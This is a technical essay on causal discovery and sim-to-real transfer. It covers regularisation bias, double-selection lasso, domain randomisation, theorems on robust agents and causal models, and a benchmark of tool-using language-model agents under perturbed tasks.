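With limited data, a penalty will also delete some real arrows. According to Peters and Bühlmann's theorem about the structural intervention distance (SID), a missing arrow can bias estimates that adjust for a variable's parents, while an extra arrow that respects the causal order does not. A stronger penalty therefore removes more of these harmless extra arrows but makes bias from missing ones more likely.

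Suppose motivation hardly affects who enrols but matters a great deal for income:

- Z = noise of variance 1
- X = 0.1Z + noise of variance 0.99
- Y = 0.5X + 2Z + noise of variance 1

The true effect of training on income is still 0.5. The correlation between motivation and training is 0.1, just below the BIC threshold for 500 people. Because the sample correlation varies by chance, BIC drops the edge Z → X in about 60% of samples rather than all of them.

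Parent adjustment then regresses income on training alone, which gives a population slope of 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. The average estimate in the affected samples is slightly better, at about 0.64, because BIC drops the arrow when the sample correlation happens to be low. In the other samples, the estimate is right on average.

Dropping the arrow also makes the estimate less precise. Motivation explains most of the variation in income, so leaving it out raises the standard error from about 0.045 to 0.10. An analyst who adjusted for motivation anyway, knowing that it came before training, would avoid the bias and get the smaller standard error. The path method would also give 0.5 here. The harm comes from using the pruned graph to choose the adjustment set.

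BIC drops this arrow less often as the sample grows, in about 29% of samples of 1,000 people and 4% of samples of 2,000. But the threshold never reaches zero, so at any sample size BIC will still often drop an arrow that is weak enough.

### How benchmarks reward deletion

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts wrong edges but does not measure this difference in harm. Vo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering-based Causal Discovery via Generalized Score Matching*, point out that SHD favours predicting too few edges. In a sparse graph there are far more chances to add a false edge than to miss a true one, so predicting too few is a safer way to keep SHD low.

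For example, suppose the true graph has ten variables and ten arrows. An algorithm that returns no arrows has an SHD of 10. An algorithm that finds all ten and adds 11 false ones in the right causal order has an SHD of 11, so it ranks worse. Yet its SID is 0, while the empty graph can give wrong answers for at least ten effects.

Vo and colleagues have a stake in this argument, because their own method often had a slightly worse SHD than its rivals but a better SID. But their results also give evidence against deleting arrows. The method estimates a causal order and uses it to correct another algorithm's graph, either by deleting arrows that contradict the order or by adding arrows that agree with it. Performance fell on two real-world networks. Vo and colleagues explain that a wrong order does more damage when it is used to delete arrows, because it removes many true ones, whereas an added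 arrow must also improve the fit.

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests NOTEARS and similar methods on data that violate their assumptions. The benchmark compares 12 algorithms under eight kinds of violation, with more than 70,000 runs. The table gives average results for linear methods on graphs with ten variables and 2,000 samples. The SID is the number of effects, out of 90, that the learned graph gets wrong.

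| Simulated data | NOTEARS: SHD | NOTEARS: SID | PC: SHD | PC: SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 1.5 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 40.9 |
| Effects that cancel | 2.7 | 3.1 | 13.9 | 40.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 58.1 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 48.0 |
| Non-linear equations | 19.0 | 58.3 | 17.1 | 64.9 |
| Standardised variables | 18.0 | 60.5 | 12.4 | 40.9 |

Yi and colleagues overstate the robustness of the linear versions of methods like NOTEARS when they conclude that these methods are robust to everything tested except a change of scale. On non-linear data, NOTEARS had a SID of 58.3, compared with 63.6 for random graphs, and it looks competitive only because the other methods also did badly. The researchers also used the best penalty for each method on each dataset, which requires knowing the true graph.

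The last row shows the effect of standardising, which gives every variable a variance of 1 and leaves the causal graph unchanged. It made no difference to PC, but the SID for NOTEARS went from nearly perfect to close to that of a random graph.

The squared-error term causes this, as the training example with just motivation and training shows. Both variables have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Whichever way the arrow points, the cause adds its full variance of 1 to the error, and the effect adds the 36% of its variance that the cause doesn't explain. The total is 1.36 in both directions.

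If we record training in units half as large, its values double and its variance becomes 4. The error is then 1 + 0.36 × 4 = 2.44 if motivation causes training, and 4 + 0.36 = 4.36 if training causes motivation, so the method picks the true direction. With units twice as large as the original ones, the variance of training is 0.25, the errors are 1.09 and 0.61, and the method picks the wrong direction. This assumes a small λ, since the change of units also affects the L1 penalty. The squared error therefore favours arrows from variables with small variances to variables with large ones.

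This tendency helps in simulations where variance grows along the causal order. In the same benchmark, a baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions had a SID of 8.4 on the original data, far better than PC's 40.9. Standardising the data raised the baseline's SID to 54.5. Yi and colleagues credit Reisach and colleagues (2021) with discovering this effect of scale.

Using the variables' scale is legitimate if all the noise terms have the same variance. Yi and colleagues cite a theorem that minimising the squared error then identifies the true graph in large samples, and it still does if the noise variances differ only slightly. Their simulated data met the equal-variance condition before standardisation. Few real datasets are likely to, because variables such as income, blood pressure and years of schooling are measured in unrelated units. A likelihood-based loss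 can remove the dependence on units, but if the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, it also removes the apparent ability to direct every arrow.

### Choosing control variables

Researchers who use the lasso to choose controls usually have a treatment, an outcome and a long list of possible confounders, but no full causal graph. The simplest method fits a penalised model of the outcome and keeps the controls with nonzero coefficients.

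This method has trouble with a variable that strongly affects the treatment and weakly affects the outcome. Suppose motivation again has a correlation of 0.8 with training but adds only 0.1 to income per unit, and the noise in income has variance 1. The partial correlation between motivation and income, given training, is then only 0.06. With 500 people, BIC would leave motivation out of the income equation in about 87% of samples. When motivation is left out, the estimated effect of training is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.58 on average, with a reported standard error of 0.045, and a 95% confidence interval would miss the true effect of 0.5 about 43% of the time.

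A penalty can cause this bias without deleting any variable. In the original training example, suppose a penalty halves the coefficient on motivation from 0.6 to 0.3. Because training is correlated with motivation, the coefficient on training absorbs some of the missing effect and rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues named this *regularisation-induced confounding* in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). It occurs here even though the data contain the confounder and the equation has the right form, because the penalty undoes part of the adjustment.

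Hahn and colleagues address this by modelling the treatment and the outcome together, so that penalising the controls does not shift their influence onto the estimated treatment effect. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) extends the idea to flexible models by adding an estimated propensity score as a predictor. This score summarises in one variable how the controls predict treatment, and including it reduces the bias in finite samples. The bias is worst when confounding is strong and the treatment effect is modest. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) still treats it as a concern, and includes a simulation where confounders strongly predict treatment but barely affect the outcome.

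Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, proposed the best-known reply, *post-double-selection*:

1. Use the lasso to predict the outcome from the controls, leaving out the treatment.
2. Use the lasso to predict the treatment from the controls.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control that survived either step, without a penalty.

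A confounder drops out only if it looks weak in both equations. The second step keeps motivation in the example where its effect on income is weak, and the first step keeps it in the earlier example where its effect on enrolment is weak.

The *Supplementary Appendix* to the same paper (2013) works out the case of a single control. Selection from one equation can miss a control whose coefficient in that equation is of order √(log n / n). If its coefficient in the other equation is large, the bias is of the same order. The standard error shrinks like 1/√n, so the worst bias, measured in standard errors, grows with the sample like √(log n). If a control can be missed only when both coefficients are small, the bias is their product, of order (log n)/n, and becomes negligible compared with the standard error. If motivation had a coefficient of 0.1 in both equations, leaving it out would shift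 the estimate by only 0.01.

### When both steps miss

Small products can add up. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, simulated 500 people and 200 candidate controls. Five of the controls mattered, each with a coefficient of 1 in both the treatment and outcome equations, and the true treatment effect was zero. The simulations differed only in how much the controls varied from person to person.

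When the controls had a standard deviation of 0.5, the lasso nearly always selected all five and the estimate was about right. At 0.15, it nearly always omitted all five in both steps. Each omitted control adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the covariance between treatment and outcome, and together they produce a bias of about 0.10, more than twice the standard error. At 0.05, the lasso omitted them too, but the resulting bias was small. The bias is therefore greatest for confounders of intermediate strength, which the lasso tends to omit even though they still affect the estimate substantially.

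Rescaling the controls does not help, because a control with little variation and a coefficient of 1 is equivalent to one with more variation and a smaller coefficient. Wüthrich and Zhu give examples of controls that normally vary little, such as indicators for rare categories and interactions between several variables.

The problem also persists in large samples. With 10,000 people, 4,000 controls and the same five that mattered, the lasso again missed all five when their standard deviation was 0.05. Belloni and colleagues' guarantee requires (k log p)/√n to approach zero, where k is the number of controls that matter and p is the number of candidates. That ratio is 0.41 here, and in practice nobody knows k.

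Wüthrich and Zhu also reanalysed data on 9,915 American households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects total wealth. With 167 controls, they got these estimates in dollars:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No controls | 35,670 |
| Double selection, half the recommended penalty | 6,432 |
| Double selection, recommended penalty | 6,624 |
| Double selection, 1.5 times the penalty | 7,475 |
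| All controls, no penalty | 6,752 |

The standard error is about 2,070 for every estimate with controls, so the choice of penalty matters little in the full sample. But in smaller samples of 400 to 1,600 households drawn from the same data, the estimates were substantially biased, and the bias depended heavily on the penalty.

They recommend checking whether the estimate stays stable when the penalty increases, and adding controls that theory suggests even if the lasso doesn't pick them. If there are fewer controls than people, an ordinary regression on all of them is a good alternative. With suitable standard errors, it was unbiased in their simulations, though its confidence intervals were somewhat wider. Choosing a smaller penalty worked when the true effect was zero but could fail when it was not, so it is not a general solution.

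All these methods take the list of candidate variables as given. Double selection cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. It may also select a collider, which happened with the method Hünermund and colleagues tested. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which variables may go on the list.

### Penalties that use a causal graph

Another approach uses a causal graph to choose which predictors to penalise. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that predict medical outcomes. The method aims to make predictions that still work in another hospital, so it does not estimate a treatment effect.

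The method first runs FCI, a discovery algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes. FCI produces a list of inputs that may cause the outcome or share a hidden cause with it. During training, the method measures how much the prediction depends on each input by multiplying the input's value by the slope of the prediction with respect to that input. It then adds a penalty proportional to the sum of these measurements for inputs not on the list.

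A simulated test used five inputs: two causes of the outcome, one symptom of it, one that was pure noise, and one that predicted the outcome in the training data but not in the test data. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.

| Model | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no penalty | 0.99 | 0.81 |
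| Neural network, weight decay | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Neural network, Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, causal inputs only | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gap between training and test scores, which Bhasker and colleagues emphasise, shrank because the training score fell. The test score was no better than without a penalty. One possible reason is that the penalty also discourages use of the symptom, which remained a good predictor in the test data. The method did shift the network's reliance towards the two causes, which could help if the symptom also became unreliable.

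On a standard simulated network for patient monitoring, a strong penalty made the model rely on the true causes of high blood pressure, but its F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary network. A weaker penalty raised the score to 0.67. The penalty also depends on the list of inputs chosen by the discovery algorithm, FCI. If FCI misses a real cause, the penalty pushes the model away from it.

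### Counting the equations that change

Counting changed equations can distinguish between graphs with the same number of arrows. In the earlier example of a publicity campaign that raises everyone's motivation, only one equation changes in the true graph. In the graph where training causes motivation, two equations change, because nothing in the graph accounts for the rise in training, and average motivation at any given level of training rises too. In the graph where skill causes training and training causes motivation, three equations change. Choosing the graph with the fewest changes gives the true graph, with its effect of 0.5.

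The preference rests on the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, which says that environments usually differ in only a few of their equations. This hypothesis can fail. For example, a second town might have motivation 0.8 units higher and a local rule that gives everyone another 0.36 units of training, so two equations differ between the towns. Average training is then 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 unit higher and motivation is 0.8 units higher, which is exactly what a change in training alone would produce under the false graph, in which training causes motivation. Because the false graph needs only one change, the penalty selects it, along with its effect of 0.98.

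In *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals for Invertible Latent Causal Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) use the same preference for a different purpose, which is to estimate *domain counterfactuals*. A domain counterfactual is what a particular observation would have looked like in another environment, such as how a patient's scan from hospital A would have looked at hospital B.

In their model, each scan comes from hidden causal variables, which a function g turns into an image. Each hospital d has its own causal equations f_d, which turn independent noise into the hidden variables. To move a scan x from hospital d to hospital d′, the method works backwards to the noise and then forwards through the other hospital's equations:

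x_{d→d′} = g(f_{d′}(f_d⁻¹(g⁻¹(x))))

A model can match the data from both hospitals perfectly and still turn each scan from hospital A into a realistic scan from hospital B that shows a different patient's anatomy. Requiring most of the equations to be the same in both hospitals allows fewer such changes.

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the error, measured as a root-mean-square distance over all observations and pairs of environments. Let k be the largest number of changed equations that the fitted model allows, and k* the true number. The bound is the sum of two parts:

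- the distance from the fitted model to the nearest model that matches the data exactly and has at most max(k, k*) changed equations;
- the largest distance from the truth to any such model.

Better fitting can reduce the first part. The second part remains even with unlimited data. If g limits how far a small change in the hidden variables can move the image, the second part is at most

√(k̃ · a + k* · b)

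where k̃ is the number of changed equations in the worst matching model. The factors a and b depend on how sharply the image responds to the hidden variables, and on the largest average squared change in any one of them between environments, in the worst matching model and in the true one respectively. Allowing fewer changes can lower the first term under the root until k reaches k*. Below that the limit stays at k*, and the fitted model may no longer be able to match the data.

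The theorem requires g to be the same in every environment and to be invertible, so that each image determines its hidden variables. The causal equations must also be invertible, with one noise term per variable, and every observation must be labelled with its environment. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. The term k* · b stays positive whenever the environments differ, so even with a perfect fit and the right k, the bound does not show that the error goes to zero.

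The method does not need the right causal graph. Many models with different hidden variables give the same domain counterfactuals, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the changed equations can always go last in the order. With six hidden variables and two changes, this leaves one pair of changed equations to fit instead of 15. The method predicts the effect of switching the whole environment, but not of setting one variable to a chosen value, and its invertibility requirement excludes interventions of the form do(X = x).

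In simulations with a known k*, models with few changed equations consistently had lower errors than models in which every equation could change. When Zhou and colleagues varied k in a simulation with two true changes, the error was lowest at k = 1, even though the model fitted the data noticeably worse. They suggest that a sudden drop in fit can indicate that k is too small.

The image tests also show a drawback of sparsity. On one set of rendered scenes, where the environment determined the background colour, the sparse model preserved the object's class in 80% of its counterfactuals, compared with 49% for the model without the restriction. But it successfully changed the environment in only 84%, compared with 92% for the unrestricted model.

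## What does domain randomisation protect against?

Counting changed equations requires data from several environments. Most researchers have only a few, but a simulator can produce as many as they need. *Domain randomisation* means training a system in many simulated environments with randomly chosen parameters, in the hope that the real environment will behave like one of them. Robotics researchers use it widely because trial and error on a real machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

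The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Build a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as friction or wind speed, and calibrate it roughly against the real system.
2. Choose a distribution over the parameters, often a uniform one over some range.
3. Draw new values at the start of each training episode, and let the policy act in that environment until the episode ends.
4. Adjust the policy to increase its average return across the draws.
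5. Run the finished policy on the real system without further training.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, write the ideal result of this procedure as

π_DR = arg max_π E_{S∼ν}[V_S(π)]

where ν is the distribution over simulators S, and V_S(π) is the total reward that policy π earns in S. They cite a 2018 project in which OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, with random friction coefficients and random object appearances.

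A simulator is a structural causal model written in code, so each random draw of its settings is an intervention on that model. Randomising a variable, such as the colour of a table, cuts the arrows into it, so the colour no longer carries information about the rest of the scene. Randomising a coefficient, such as friction, changes one equation but leaves every arrow in place.

### Breaking a shortcut

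Suppose a robot sorts objects into two bins, and half of the objects belong in each. In the training images, colour indicates the right bin 95% of the time and shape 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that colour is right are 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for shape, so the most accurate rule follows colour even when shape disagrees. This rule is 95% accurate on the training images, but its accuracy falls to 5% if a new supplier reverses the colours.

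If the simulator colours every object at random, colour is useless to the learner, so it has to use shape. It then scores 80% with either supplier.

| What the simulator randomises | Rule learned | Accuracy with the old colours | Accuracy with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Colour | 95% | 5% |
| Colour | Shape | 80% | 80% |
| Shape | Colour | 95% | 5% |
| Both | None | 50% | 50% |

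Randomising colour lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points for as long as the old colours last. It also fails to protect the learner if it covers too few images. If the simulator recolours only a share r of the images, and the learner cannot tell which ones, colour matches the bin in 0.95 − 0.45r of all images. That stays above 80%, the accuracy possible without colour, until r reaches one third. A learner trained with 30% random colours would therefore still follow colour, and its accuracy would still fall to 5% when the colours changed.

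Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, also treat domain randomisation as a set of interventions. They warn that performance on the real robot can get worse if designers vary irrelevant factors, or vary the right ones too much or too little. They consider a change safe if it leaves the task's rewards and dynamics as they were. If the task is to reach the red object, for example, designers can safely change the colour of the background but not of the object. The changes don't have to be realistic, so designers can use textures that never occur in the real world.

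To apply this condition, the designer must already know part of the causal graph. For example, if wet floors look darker, a floor's colour is a clue to how slippery it is, and a simulator that colours floors at random would teach the robot to ignore that clue.

Mozifian and colleagues found that random colours and textures alone were not always enough, because a neural network could still learn features specific to the environments it had trained in. Their method, IBIT, therefore adds an *invariance objective*. The method turns each image x into a code φ(x), and trains the codes so that the distance between two of them matches the difference in what happens next:

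‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≈ |difference in reward| + γ · (distance between predicted next states)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1. Two images of the arm in the same position should therefore get the same code, whatever the background. A variant called IBIT-REx also penalises differences in prediction error between environments.

On a real robot arm, IBIT touched the target in 8 of 10 trials, IBIT-REx in 7, and a method with no invariance objective in 5. This is weak evidence, since two equally good methods would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The simulated tests, with ten random seeds each, also favoured the invariance objective. Without it, the policy failed in environments it had not seen, although every method struggled on one task. Mozifian and colleagues also report that the results were sensitive to the training settings.

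### A range around the wrong answer

Suppose the training agency chooses its policy with a simulator that has the arrow from training to skill (X → M) reversed, which gives an effect of −0.3 instead of 0.5. The designers are unsure of the coefficients, so they vary each one by up to 30% in either direction. The simulated effect ranges from −0.39 to −0.21. The programme looks harmful in every simulated environment, so the agency closes it.

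With the right graph, the same 30% variation gives effects from 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.39 = 0.002 to 1.3 × 1.04 − 0.21 = 1.14, with an average of 0.5. This range is about six times as wide as the one from the wrong graph. A designer who used the spread of results to measure uncertainty would therefore place more trust in the simulator with the wrong graph.

Widening the range doesn't solve the problem. For the simulated effect to reach 0.5, the direct coefficient would have to vary by 267%, from −1.1 to 0.5. The average would still be −0.3, so an agency that chose the amount of training in advance to maximise the average return would choose the same amount as before. Even the one simulator with the right effect on income would predict no change in skill, which actually rises by 1 per unit of training. The designers could also randomise the arrows, but this would help only if some of the candidate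 graphs had an arrow from training to skill.

Randomisation can make up for some missing arrows. The robot simulator from the first section, for example, computes friction without using temperature. If the designers vary friction over a range that covers both hot and cold days, the policy learns to handle every value in that range, whatever causes the variation.

The missing arrow matters again if friction changes in a way the simulator never shows. For example, the robot's motors might heat up as it works, making friction drift during an episode, while the simulator keeps friction constant within each episode. Randomisation can compensate for a missing cause that only changes a parameter within the chosen range, but it does not teach the policy about effects of its own actions that the simulator leaves out.

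### When one simulator matches reality

Chen and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that one of the simulators matches the real system exactly, though nobody knows which. Under this assumption, they prove how well a randomised policy can do. They measure the *sim-to-real gap*, which is how much less total reward the randomised policy earns on the real system than the best policy for that system.

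They also assume that training finds the policy with the best average return, and that any state can be reached from any other within D steps on average. Without the second assumption, one early mistake could be permanent, and the gap could grow in proportion to the number of steps, H.

The policy also needs a memory. Suppose the agency has two simulators, with effects of 0.5 and −0.3, and decides each month whether to provide a unit of training at no cost. A policy without memory is based on the average effect of 0.1, so it always provides the training. If the true effect is −0.3, each person loses 30 units of income over 100 months. If one month's results are enough to tell the two simulators apart, an agency using a policy with memory can provide training once, see incomes fall and stop, so each person loses only 0.3 units.

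In robotics, the memory is usually a recurrent neural network, which can learn to recognise the current environment from what has happened so far. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) makes this inference explicit. It starts from a known causal model, treats each possible environment as an intervention on that model, and updates the probability of each environment as observations arrive.

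Chen and colleagues' bounds rest on a short argument. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators, so its losses total at most MC. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its total loss can't be higher. Since no loss can be negative, the randomised policy loses at most MC in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality.

The remaining work is to find a policy with a small C. This gives three main results:

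| Set of simulators | Bound on the gap after H steps |
|---|---|
| M simulators, each clearly different from the others | Proportional to D · M³, and grows only like (log H)³ |
| M simulators, some possibly very similar | On the order of D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | Roughly √H, divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, plus a term for how close that is |

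In all three cases, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as H grows. For the second case, Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a gap of smaller order than √(DMH).

The third bound shows one problem with varying the parameters too widely. Doubling the range of one parameter halves the probability of drawing a value near the true one, which doubles the main term of the bound. Doubling the ranges of ten parameters multiplies that term by about 1,000.

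*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises how quickly this kind of bound worsens as the number of simulators grows, which it says happens partly because uniform randomisation ignores any existing data from the real system. *Offline* domain randomisation uses such data to fit the distribution over simulators before training. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), later work proves that this approach is statistically consistent, and that domain randomisation is asymptotically efficient for linear systems.

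None of this helps the agency with the reversed arrow. Training is harmful in every version of its simulator, so even a policy with a perfect memory never tries it and never gets a result that could correct the error. The policy loses 0.5 per person every month it runs.

### Do robust agents learn the true graph?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. The theorem concerns changes to the real system, so it doesn't show that enough randomisation would correct a wrong graph.

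In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as setting it to 1 or adding 2. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent knows which mixture is in use when it decides.

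Their first theorem is that if the agent decides optimally under every mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, for example ones that make a variable change how much utility varies but not its average.

The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose X and Y are each either 0 or 1, with no hidden common cause, and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly without seeing X. In the data, Y is 1 in 60% of all cases and in 80% of the cases where X is 1. Let q be the probability that Y = 1 after do(X = 1). If X causes Y, then q = 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so q = 0.6.

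If a mixture applies do(X = 1) with probability p and do(Y = 0) otherwise, the probability that Y = 1 is pq, where q is the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1). The best guess for Y therefore switches from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5/q, which is 0.625 if X causes Y and 0.833 if Y causes X. An observer could tell which variable causes the other from the value of p at which the agent switches.

The second theorem allows the agent a regret of up to δ under every mixture. In the example, a wrong guess gives a regret of |2pq − 1|, so the agent can switch its guess at any p where this is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.8, it switches between p = 0.594 and p = 0.656, and an observer would estimate q as between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error in the recovered model grows linearly with δ when δ is small. The recovered graph can therefore lack edges whose effects are smaller than this error.

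A third theorem gives the converse. An approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies, and the regret again grows linearly with the model's error.

These results have several conditions:

- The interventions must cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot observe.
- The agent's decision must not influence the environment variables that affect utility. A forecaster meets this condition, but the training agency does not, because its decision changes people's skill. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and the title of a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* announces an extension of this kind.
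- Selection bias and new variables are excluded, because local interventions do not naturally represent them.

The theorem also concerns only the system that the interventions change. Suppose a forecaster predicts incomes well under every local intervention in the agency's reversed simulator. The theorem then implies that the forecaster has learned the simulator's graph, in which training does not raise skill. More thorough randomisation would only make the forecaster's model match that wrong graph more closely.

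The theorem implies that any robust agent must have learned a causal model, but not that randomised training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, even if it has an incentive to learn it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Suppose an agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then reveals the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

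√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 50 would reveal that probability to within about 0.11. The recovered model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, which is enough for planning, but it does not show which variables within the next state cause which others. The result also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, so it does not cover a move from a simulator to a different real system.

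### When every simulator shares the error

Even a small error can matter if the policy must respect a strict limit and every simulator errs in the same direction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the randomised policy is unsafe.

A robot chooses between two actions, and each leads to one of two places. In the first place, the robot receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. In the second, it receives neither. Its cost budget allows it to enter the first place with probability at most 0.51.

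| Action | Chance of the first place, every simulator | Chance of the first place, reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Action A earns more and just meets the budget in every simulator, so the randomised policy takes it. In reality, A goes over the budget, and only action B is safe. This also happens if the errors are 0.001 or smaller.

With errors of 0.01, the cost exceeds the budget by only about 2%, and the excess shrinks with the error. The example therefore proves that domain randomisation cannot guarantee safety, but not that the violations will be large.

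As and colleagues' method, SPiDR, adds a safety margin. At each step of training, it asks several simulators with different parameters to predict the next state, and it raises the cost when they disagree:

adjusted cost = cost + λ · (total variance of the predicted next states)

The policy then learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. As and colleagues prove that the policy will stay within its budget in reality if the extra cost is always at least the greatest difference between the simulators and the real system, multiplied by a factor for how quickly costs can build up.

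As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. On both robots, ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both settings. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, a rival method run at its default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials. SPiDR needed modest extra computation. On the three simulated tasks where they varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to stay within the limit.

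One of the simulated tests resembles a structural error, because the simulator used to train a race car lacked some of the physics in the test environment. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit in this test, so its safety margin can cover some effects that the training simulator leaves out.

However, disagreement among simulators does not reveal an error that they all share. Every version of the agency's reversed simulator predicts that training has no effect on skill, so they all agree on a wrong prediction. The proof that disagreement is a good enough substitute for the true error limits this problem by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators and that the predicted next states always vary by some minimum amount.

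### Language models that use tools

Language-model agents that call external tools, such as search or booking services, face a similar gap between clean training data and real use. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 single-turn tasks and altered them in 22 ways, based on documented failures. They divide the changes into four groups:

- **Observation:** typos or rewording in the user's request or the tool descriptions.
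- **Action:** an extra tool that has the same name as the right one or does something similar.
- **Reward:** misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, such as a more expensive tool with a name that ends in "Budget".
- **Transition:** an error message, such as a timeout, in response to the first call.

Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when observations changed, mostly by 10 to 20 when actions changed, by about 30 when transitions changed, and by about 40 when rewards changed. Larger models were not consistently more robust. When rewards changed, accuracy fell by 51 points for the 32-billion-parameter version of one model and by 43 for the 8-billion version.

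Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered tasks, and compared it with a public model trained the same way on clean tasks. The altered tasks included changes to observations, actions and rewards, but no transition errors.

| | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
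| Points lost: observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Points lost: action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Points lost: reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Points lost: transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The gain on reward changes resembles the colour example. A name like "Budget" is a convenient clue to a tool's cost, and altered training tasks make that clue unreliable. Training also included action changes, but the loss on those did not improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's capacity is the limit there.

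The gain on transition errors is more surprising, because the model never saw any in training. It did better because it gave up less often. After an error message, the model trained on clean tasks made no second call in 380 of 1,194 cases, compared with about 240 for the other model. The number of wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

But the benchmark gives full credit for retrying with the right tool, whatever the error was. Retrying makes sense after a timeout but does not help if a password has expired. Some of the measured gain may therefore depend on the benchmark's causal assumption that errors go away on the second attempt.

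A further test measured how well the training transfers to an unseen kind of change. The model trained on clean tasks was right on 18.8% of tasks with reward changes. Training on only observation and action changes raised this to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included reward changes raised it to 30.3%. Training without reward changes therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that training with them gave.

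These results come from single-turn tasks and one small model. The only closed commercial model in the comparison was o4-mini, from 2025, and current systems may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the training would work as well for larger models.

### Repairing the simulator with real data

Real data might supply a missing arrow when randomisation cannot. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying the cause of a gap between simulation and reality before changing anything, because different causes need different remedies. Calibration can correct for a delayed command, but a simulator that ignores an object's bending needs a better model.

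Several recent methods keep the simulator's structure and adjust the rest. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) learns a causal graph in simulation, transfers it unchanged to a real robot, and uses a small amount of real data to recalibrate the probabilities. It relies on earlier work in a more limited scenario, which found that graphs learned separately in simulation and in the real world were consistent. Reusing the simulated graph saves a lot of data if it matches the real one, but recalibration alone cannot correct the graph if it doesn't.

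Other methods depend less on an explicit graph. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes SimDist, which trains a neural network in simulation and then uses real data to update only the part that predicts how the environment changes. The network could then learn a dependence missing from the simulator, provided it receives the relevant variables as inputs and the real data show their effects. The survey also describes DayDreamer, which avoids the simulator's missing dependences by training only on real data. Such training is practical only where hardware is available and failures are tolerable.

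Learning the structure itself is a more direct approach. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Peide Huang and colleagues on closing the sim-to-real gap with differentiable causal discovery, the family of methods that includes NOTEARS. The limits on learning a graph from data, described in earlier sections, apply to any such method.

The training example shows how calibration can hide a structural error. Suppose the simulator uses M → X → Z, the Markov equivalent graph that gives an effect of 0.18. This simulator can match the agency's records perfectly. With more records, offline domain randomisation would therefore produce an increasingly narrow distribution around that effect.

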